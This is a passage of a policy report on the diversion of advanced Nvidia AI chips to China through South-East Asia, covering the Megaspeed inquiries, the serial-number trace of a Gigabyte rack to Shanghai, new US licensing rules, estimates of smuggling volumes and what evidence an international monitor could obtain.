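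On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its chips. The inventory could answer much of the allegation of physical diversion if it listed serial numbers and locations and someone independent tested the machines. At roughly $280,000 for an eight-chip server, close to the prices in the Zheng and Lui cases, $4.6 billion would buy about 16,000 servers. They would draw around 160 megawatts before cooling, so the data centres' electricity records should show whether close to that many were running. The true number may be quite different, because Megaspeed probably also bought newer and more expensive systems.

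### The American and Singaporean inquiries

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a government statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. It had not charged Megaspeed by late November, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

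The no-sell list may not have ended Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia hardware. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that the company's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. The later imports could have been old orders or goods that Nvidia's decision did not cover. But Nvidia can cut off a customer only if the server makers also refuse to sell to it.

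Singapore police are investigating whether companies falsely declared that servers were going to Malaysia. In February 2026, the government barred Alice Huang from re-entering the country, saying she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. There is no confirmed public report of charges against her or Megaspeed in Singapore. The fraud charges against the Aperia executives belong to a separate case.

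### The Entity List designation

On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The others are Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand), and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to the notice quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A committee of officials from five departments made the decision and did not have to find that any company had diverted a chip. The notice did not identify the products or their intended recipients. The listing is therefore weaker evidence than an indictment, and much weaker than a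 conviction.

Two of the companies dispute their connection to the affair. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, as Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reported. MSFusion denied any equity relationship with Megaspeed. However, a Malaysian developer that is selling it land for a data centre had described it in stock exchange filings as a Megaspeed subsidiary. (Press reports also disagree over how many of the seven are Malaysian. The trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion, and the "PT" in PT Megaspeed International is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.)

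The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the Commerce Department's delay in listing Megaspeed, and that Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that it was holding back several other Chinese technology companies. The delay may therefore have had more to do with a general pause than with Megaspeed.

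Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips. BIS had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. This seems right for the chips in these cases, but the omission matters more for weaker chips, which the separate rule may not cover.

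The listing also prompted Malaysia's trade ministry to say it would advise data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. For a cloud company that rents data-centre space, that could be more disruptive than losing a supplier that had already stopped selling to it.

### The rack in Shanghai

The Shanghai case concerns a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system in which 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips work together as one machine. It weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. The Rakyat Post reported that Gigabyte shipped one to a customer in Malaysia as a sample unit in late 2025, followed by smaller deliveries. Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit it needed and that the customer had promised in writing not to divert the equipment.

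An order for a single rack would not have looked odd, because a data-centre company might well test one before buying more. The sale needed no US licence unless the customer had a Chinese parent. Sending the rack on to China would have required a US licence and, because the shipment came after July 2025, a Malaysian permit.

The rack next appeared in Chinese financing documents. Companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money using computing equipment as collateral, which a lender can claim if the borrower does not repay. The documents included serial numbers, since lenders need an exact description of collateral to prevent a borrower from swapping it for something cheaper or pledging it twice.

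On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had used the serial numbers to identify the restricted Blackwell chips in a Gigabyte system at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Reuters reported the same week that, according to Chinese central bank records, companies linked to her had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise financing, much of it at the same data centre. A GB300 rack probably costs around $4 million, so the Gigabyte system would account for less than 2% of that sum. The rest may include equipment that Chinese companies can buy legally, so the $270 million is not an estimate of the value of smuggled chips.

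Gigabyte then compared the numbers with its sales records. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg's report, its spokesman Vincent Liu said the numbers matched shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it got there.

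### What the serial numbers prove

The match links documents that the borrower and lender used to secure a loan with Gigabyte's own record of a sale. Gigabyte also had a commercial reason to hope the numbers would not match, since its share price fell nearly 6% that morning. The numbers in the Chinese documents therefore very likely belong to a real rack that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia.

The documents are slightly weaker evidence that the rack is in Shanghai. A dishonest borrower could list a machine it did not have and copy the serial number from a genuine label, so that it matched Gigabyte's records. But the borrower would have needed access to the rack or its paperwork, and the lender had a financial reason to check that the machine was there. The simplest explanation is that the rack went to Shanghai. An inspector with access to the building could settle the question by reading the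 identity numbers stored in the rack's electronics.

Even if the rack is there, the serial numbers don't show who sent it. The Malaysian customer may have ordered it for a Chinese buyer from the start, or sold it in good faith to another Malaysian company that shipped it abroad. Somebody could also have rerouted it before it reached the customer's data centre. Gigabyte's records identify the original buyer, and the financing documents identify people connected with the rack at the end, but no public information covers the months in between.

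The rack has been traced only as far as a Gigabyte customer, which Gigabyte has not named. Gigabyte also declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Alice Huang's reported link to the Shanghai data centre makes a connection to Megaspeed plausible, but Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and, by Megaspeed's account, after Huang had left the company. The buyer could be Speedmatrix, another company acting for the same people, or an unrelated business.

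Gigabyte asked the customer for an explanation and said it would stop supplying the customer if they had broken their agreement. Malaysian customs could trace the rack further by looking for its import declaration and any permit to re-export it. On 30 November Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. That was only one working day after Bloomberg's report, so the lack of contact does not show that they had decided to ignore the rack.

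In this case, Gigabyte identified the first buyer over a weekend using only a serial number. The Chinese tenders that Reuters found in 2024 did not lead back to the companies that first bought the servers.

### The licensing rule of 19 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended licence-free sales to most Malaysian buyers. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "an unacceptable risk of diversion". It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS was still inviting comments. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.)

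The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within each country. A Malaysian company may therefore need American permission to transfer a server to another company in Kuala Lumpur. If the rack found in Shanghai was sold within Malaysia before it left, a similar sale would now need a licence.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the parties meet certain reporting requirements. A Microsoft-owned data centre in Johor can still receive chips without a licence, but an independent Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS will hold an application for each licensed sale, so its officers will have a named buyer and a declared location to check, though the application will still depend on what the buyer chooses to disclose. Shipments already in transit on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

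The rule also restricts remote access, the practice at issue in the reports about Alibaba. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. That equals the full power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

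Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, are exempt. Suppliers must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide that information as a red flag.

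The remote-access part may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale observed that BIS had previously supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. Companies could use that history to argue that BIS has exceeded its powers under the existing statute. The licence requirement for chips physically sent to Malaysia has a stronger legal basis, since BIS has long controlled exports by destination.

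BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. Malaysia's tone changed soon afterwards. On 13 November its trade ministry had said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. On 30 November deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that the government had directed operators of data centres with advanced chips to follow the new American rule. It is unclear what penalty, if any, Malaysian law provides for operators that ignore the direction.

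Johari had said earlier in the month that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. On 30 November, the day Gigabyte declined to name its customer, he also asked Nvidia to tell the Malaysian government who was buying its chips in Malaysia.

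## How the diversions came to light, and how many did not

Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought eight sets of criminal cases over AI chips since 2025. In five of them, nobody has disclosed what first made an authority or company suspect a diversion. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, the case over the 750-server order apparently did too, and the Taiwanese case began with false export paperwork.

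The five cases in which prosecutors have not disclosed what first alerted the authorities are all American, and they include every American case in which prosecutors say chips reached China. Prosecutors may be protecting an informant or an intelligence source. The cases with a known trigger could therefore be a poor sample of how the authorities usually find smugglers.

Malaysian customs officers have also found servers in transit, though there is no confirmed report of charges. On 15 October 2026, they inspected a shipment in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The servers had been declared as electric components and were going from one Asian country to another without the required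 Malaysian permit. Customs blamed a syndicate that it linked to five smuggling attempts, including a shipment of 72 servers in June.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* valued the June shipment at about $13 million and all the linked seizures at more than $25 million. The June and October shipments make up nearly all of that total, so the other three attempts were probably small.

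In the table, "not disclosed" means that neither the official announcements nor press accounts of the court papers give the first signal. Other filings may contain it.

| Case | First signal | Who held it | What has confirmed the diversion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A guilty plea that very likely belongs to this case | What led agents to search the office |
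| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Anonymous tip | An unknown writer | No plea or verdict | Where the servers went after Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No reported plea or verdict | What exposed the scheme before the last two exports |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan, Houston | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Hsu's guilty plea; nothing yet against Gong or Yuan | Why agents stopped the chips in Atlanta |
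| Super Micro and Company-1, New York | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Sun's guilty plea | How much of the $2.5 billion reached China |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Anonymous email to BIS, by the fuller account | Somebody with access to the buyers' emails | No reported plea; the known orders failed | Who sent the email |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No plea or verdict | How agents obtained the email to a Malaysian official |
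| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | False export paperwork | Customs or the coast guard | One reported confession; no verdict | Which agency noticed first |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, no reported charges | Inspection of cargo | Malaysian customs | The seized servers | Why officers picked the shipment, and who sent it |
| Megaspeed, no charges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nothing public | Whether all its chips are still in South-East Asia |
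| Rack in Shanghai, no charges | Serial numbers in Chinese loan documents | The borrower and lender, then reporters | Gigabyte's sales records | Who sent it from Malaysia |

### Finding a diversion and proving one

An investigator can find a diversion with only a good reason to look, but to convict somebody, prosecutors must also prove who was responsible and, in an American court, that the person acted wilfully. Most sources of evidence in these cases have helped much more with one of these tasks than with the other.

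Tips have helped investigators find suspects. The email to BIS in early 2024 included screenshots of the buyers' correspondence, which gave agents names two years before border officers took Kelly's phone. But a jury would want to know who wrote the email and how the writer got the screenshots. The messages on the phone are better evidence because the defendants wrote them to each other.

Suppliers' questions can also expose a false customer, as they did with the 750 servers, but authorities learn about it only if the supplier reports its suspicion. There is no public evidence that Super Micro's compliance staff told BIS about their doubts about Company-1.

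Seized phones and laptops have provided some of the strongest evidence of intent, but agents normally obtain them after identifying a suspect. Investigators have mostly used bank records the same way, to show who paid a known suspect. A bank's suspicious activity report could prompt an investigation, but prosecutors have not publicly credited one with starting an AI chip case.

Stopping a shipment comes closest to both exposing a diversion and providing the evidence to prosecute it. An officer who opens a box marked "electric components" and finds AI servers has physical proof of a false declaration, but may still know nothing about the buyer. If the officer seizes the goods openly, everyone else involved has a reason to delete their messages. The agents in New Jersey learned much more because the network believed a thief had taken its equipment.

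The end-use check in Singapore cast serious doubt on ALX's stated customer, but a similar audit of Megaspeed is harder to interpret. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) summarises reports that Nvidia carried out the audit in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

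Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. The first count justified further investigation, though chips can be missing from a list for innocent reasons, such as a delayed data centre. The reliability of the later count depends on how Nvidia inspected the warehouses, because Company-1's warehouses allegedly also appeared to hold the right number of servers. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked.

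No prosecution is publicly known to have begun with trade statistics, which can reveal unusual shipments but usually not who is behind them. Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), which relied on a social media post of Taiwanese trade data. But Malaysia was also building real data centres, and legitimate buyers were rushing to beat the May licensing deadline.

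Individual export declarations are more useful than national totals, but in the Houston investigation they seem to have helped only after agents had the shipper's name.

Public filings can identify a particular machine, as the Shanghai loan documents did, but most buyers have no reason to publish what they own. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reported. That would fill seven ordinary servers. C4ADS thought the true volume was almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

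### Estimates of the whole trade

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimates. CNAS (2023) forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

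CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy large orders directly from server makers and send some of the chips on. For each route, the researchers chose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, drawing on press reports where they could. A computer then repeatedly picked random values from those ranges and recorded the totals. This technique, a Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer, but it can't correct an input that is wrong.

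As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate how many chips they have, and several may advertise the same stock.

The research organisation Epoch AI published a more detailed model, *Diversion and resale*, in April 2026. It estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Faster chips count as more than one H100. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

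Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China by combining the results of two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by what each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market, which gave 700,000.

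The agreement between the two results is encouraging, but both are very uncertain. The model allows a vendor to sell anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year in normal times. About nine-tenths of the 282,000 comes from Company-1 and Megaspeed. If Nvidia really has accounted for Megaspeed's chips, the allegations shrink to about 171,000. (The model does allow for this, since it treats the number Megaspeed sent to China as anything from zero to 50,000 chips.)

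The next table converts the estimates to ordinary chip counts where possible. The ranges in the first three rows are the 90% ranges from Epoch AI's comparison of the models. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, built on the CNAS work.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
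| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 chips | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years, to November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | None given |

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives its smuggling estimate as 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted that to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips by dividing it by the power rating of a single chip. That count is probably too high, because the processors, fans and networking equipment in servers also use power. At 10 to 14 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 860,000 to 1.2 million chips. SemiAnalysis did not publish its own chip count or explain which equipment the power figure includes.

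Trade data can point to smuggling without relying on indictments or vendors' claims. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because a trader who hides the destination from Malaysian customs has less to fear from declaring the servers in China, where selling them is legal. But countries often record the same trade differently, for example when goods pass through a free-trade zone, so smuggling may not account for the whole gap.

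### Converting dollars into chips

Prosecutors usually announce a dollar value, while most of the estimates count chips. The Earthmade indictment gives a price for converting between them. Lui allegedly ordered 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, the $300 million in his case would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server.

Using the price in the purchase order that CRN found, about $266,000 per server, gives a similar estimate of around 9,000 chips. The Center for AI Safety, a campaigning and research organisation, values the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate at $5–7 billion. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, above the $35,000 implied by Lui's order.

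Converting dollars to chips can still produce large errors. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the $300 million is what Chinese buyers paid, it represents only about 4,300 to 5,700 chips. The count also depends on the model. The servers seized in Kuala Lumpur in October 2026 averaged about $407,000 each, while those seized in June averaged about $181,000.

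At the $281,000 price, the $510 million of Company-1 servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China would contain about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion would contain about 71,000. The real number may be lower because many of those servers contained the newer B200.

### Why the cases don't yield a detection rate

By the same conversion, the shipments that prosecutors have quantified and say reached China total roughly 27,000 chips. Company-1 and Earthmade account for about 23,000 of them. The rest come from the Houston, Florida, Taiwan and ALX cases, with Epoch AI estimating 1,600 chips for ALX.

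A broader count would include all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases and the Singapore case, which involved $390 million of transactions according to prosecutors quoted in a Reuters report that CNAS cites. That would bring the total to about 95,000 chips. The range of 27,000 to 95,000 chips is 6% to 20% of Epoch AI's central estimate, but that may not be the share of smuggling that the authorities catch.

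Epoch AI's estimate of total diverted chips is a poor basis for calculating the share detected, mainly because it already assumes that share. Epoch AI scaled up the known cases by assuming that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of diverted chips, so dividing the known cases by the estimate largely gives back that 25%. The figure draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's text gives the plausible range as 10–80%, while a footnote gives 10–60%.

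Only a small part of the prosecuted total is proven. Hsu's plea is the clearest admission, and it covers 1,776 chips that reached China, according to Epoch AI. Prosecutions also lag by years, so the authorities may already know about diversions from 2025 that will not appear in an indictment until 2027. A single arrest can also expose earlier shipments that nobody noticed at the time. Agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta, but his plea covers the whole scheme. Investigators may therefore eventually discover a much larger share of smuggling than they stop.

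The people who get caught are probably not typical either. The known cases include a property company with no property sales and a buyer who copied a Chinese firm into emails with the supplier. A careful smuggler with a working data centre would be harder to find, and may also move more chips.

A better measure would need a list of smuggled servers compiled independently of the prosecutions. If researchers found the serial numbers of a reasonably representative sample of 1,000 restricted servers in China, and investigators already knew about 200 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of around 20%. The Shanghai loan documents show that serial numbers sometimes become public, but they cover only one rack, which is far too small a sample.

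### Inspectors, rewards and location checks

BIS has little capacity to look for missing chips. The latest confirmed figures are from 2024, when it had 11 officers abroad and carried out just over 1,440 end-use checks across all kinds of controlled goods. According to CNAS, the bureau's annual budget was $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the next fiscal year. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million, while the export enforcement budget was $55 million.

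More inspectors would help only if they knew where to go, and several proposals are meant to give them better leads. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, the think tank CSIS proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require approved carriers and tagged shipments.

Congress has considered paying informants through the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. A House committee approved that chamber's version on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). On 20 May, the Senate took up an amended text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), and passed it unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. There is no confirmed report of a vote by the full House.

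Under the House version, an informant whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10–30% of the money, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Foreigners could also claim the reward, which matters because a warehouse worker in Malaysia may know more than anybody in California. But the reward depends on somebody paying a large fine. A shell company such as Hao Global has little money to collect a fine from, and an informant who stops a sale before any chips move might receive nothing. The bill would work best against large companies with money, whose employees also have the most to lose by speaking.

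The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported AI chips are. As of 1 December 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act's provisions in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate's version already contained them, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

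The strictest option in the bill is for a chip to send signals that reveal its location. A computer at a known site could send the chip a message and time the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet, so an inspector would still have to follow up.

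The committee text would let the Commerce Department choose a weaker method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that one permitted option is a "periodic" audit, which need not be unannounced. The criticism is fair, since Company-1 allegedly had time to organise a shuttle bus for the people preparing its warehouses. The department would also have a year after the law passed to introduce the requirement.

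The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the company put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

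### Nvidia's case against large-scale smuggling

For years Nvidia maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported in 2025 that the company also called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition". Nvidia has cited the lack of support and repairs, as well as the bulk of its newest systems. Jensen Huang has said that a GB300 rack would be difficult to smuggle because of its size and weight.

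Nvidia also denies that it should have been suspicious of Company-1, whose purchases would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country that had only a few hundred megawatts. A spokesperson told reporters that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, not a "red flag", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The spokesperson added that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, had made enough progress that buyers in China did not need to smuggle.

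The claim that smuggling is impractical has not held up. Hsu and Sun have admitted taking part in it. Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in three months of 2025, according to contracts that the Financial Times reviewed, and a GB300 rack that Gigabyte sold to Malaysia very likely ended up in Shanghai. Parts of the argument are still reasonable, since new cloud companies do order equipment before their buildings are ready, and operating thousands of chips without the manufacturer's help must be expensive.

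There is less public evidence about how well the smuggled systems work. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings, but if they are accurate, a leading developer finds the servers useful enough to pay for.

Huang abandoned the denial at the Senate hearing on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman, as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and that the diversions happened further down the supply chain, among "our customers’ customers’ customer."

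## What evidence an international monitor could obtain

American prosecutors have to prove that a particular person knew sending the chips was illegal. An international monitor checking compliance with an AI agreement, without powers of arrest or search, would only have to find out whether the chips are at their declared locations and, if they are not, which government should explain. Phone messages and undercover work matter most for proving intent, so a monitor could often manage without them, though it would still struggle to identify who was behind a diversion.

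### Which evidence needs police powers

A monitor could demand evidence that states had bound themselves to provide, but it would need the holder's consent for anything the holder was free to withhold. Because treaties bind states, even a monitor with broad rights could not order a server maker or a freight company to answer its questions. Each member state would have to pass a law requiring its companies to report.

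| Evidence | Who can obtain it now | Whether a monitor could have it | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on phones and laptops | Police and border officers, by search or seizure | Not at all, unless a state passes them on | Kelly's "GPU Partnership" chat |
| Undercover conversations | Police | Not at all, unless a state passes them on | The worker's remark about "export purposes" in New Jersey |
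| A suspect's bank records | Police, through a court or a legal order | Not at all, though a company may show its own statements by consent | Earthmade's $176 million from Malaysia |
| Stopped cargo | Customs officers and police | By consent; states could also accept a duty to report each seizure | The 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport |
| Sales records and serial numbers | The companies, and police with an order | By consent now; by right if members make companies report | Gigabyte's trace of the Shanghai rack |
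| Customs files, licence files and notes of end-use checks | The state that holds them | By consent now; by right under an agreement | The "adapters" in the Houston export filings |
| Running servers in a data centre | The operator and anyone it admits | By right only where an agreement gives access | Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips |
| Court papers, trade data, tenders and loan registers | Anyone | Freely, for as long as states publish them | The Chinese loan documents |

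An international monitor could obtain some police evidence from court papers, where prosecutors quote it, as they did with the group chat about relabelling in Gong's case. But prosecutors publish it late, and only in countries that bring cases.

A monitor might have had a right to see some of the evidence that American agents presumably obtained with police powers. For example, the Los Angeles Times reported on an email that allegedly told a Malaysian official where Lui's 27 servers had gone. If the official kept the email, it was in a government file from early 2024. A monitor entitled to see Malaysia's customs correspondence could have found it without seizing anything, provided that someone knew to search for it.

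In the Houston investigation, an international monitor could have obtained the false export declarations by right and the warehouse representative's photographs with consent, but it could not have posed as a thief to find out who was paying.

Public trade data would be a poor substitute for the customs files. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, but the published category includes cheap notebooks as well as AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. A monitor with access to the individual declarations would see each shipment's value, recipient and more detailed product code.

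### The UN panel on North Korea

The best-documented body of this kind is the Panel of Experts that monitored United Nations sanctions on North Korea from 2009 to 2024. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* called for up to seven experts to "gather, examine and analyze information" from states, UN bodies and others, particularly on breaches. The experts worked under a sanctions committee of the Council's 15 members.

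The resolution gave the panel no power to demand an answer. The Council only "urges" states to cooperate fully with it and supply any information they have. According to a United Nations page on the mandate, states are also encouraged to invite the panel to investigate alleged violations and examine seized goods. But any state that inspected or seized suspect cargo had to report the details promptly to the committee.

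The panel reported sending 44 official requests and receiving 17 replies in the period covered by its 2013 report (United Nations, 2013). Over the next nine months, it received 32 replies to 64 requests (United Nations, 2014). These figures include letters to companies and individuals, and some replies may have come later. Still, a monitor that depends on letters should expect about half of them to go unanswered.

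The missing half probably includes the people who matter most. A former coordinator of the panel wrote in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that neither sanctions evaders nor the states helping them responded helpfully to any request in two years.

States also broke the firmer rule by failing to report inspections and seizures that the panel knew about. The panel noticed, too, that some governments had imposed their own sanctions on people and companies without sharing the information behind those decisions. A duty to report is useful, but a monitor cannot enforce it for seizures it never learns about.

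### Three standards of proof

The panel had no fixed legal test for deciding whether a breach had occurred. It said it tried to maintain "high evidentiary standards" without a court's power to compel evidence. It relied on its experts' own observations, information from states and private individuals, and public sources. It considered the identity of each source and looked for corroboration wherever possible. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) describes the working methods of such panels, including their standards of evidence, as ad hoc and flexible.

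In practice, politics limited the panel's findings more than this loose standard did. The experts could publish only what they all agreed on, and the former coordinator says the Russian and Chinese members used this rule to block individual investigations. Much of the panel's work started from intelligence that governments shared after removing sensitive details. Governments became less willing to share it once they saw that the best material would not be published. A chip monitor that relied on governments' intelligence could easily have the same problem.

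The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, works to a very different standard. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. If the agency can't verify that no material has been diverted, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council without having to show where any missing material went or who took it.

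The difference matters when someone refuses to cooperate. If an American prosecutor cannot get a document, the resulting gap in the case benefits the defendant. The UN panel could report that a company had not replied, but it then had to find the facts elsewhere. The IAEA can treat a state's failure to account for its nuclear material as a finding in itself.

### The panel's successor and the inspectors' rights of access

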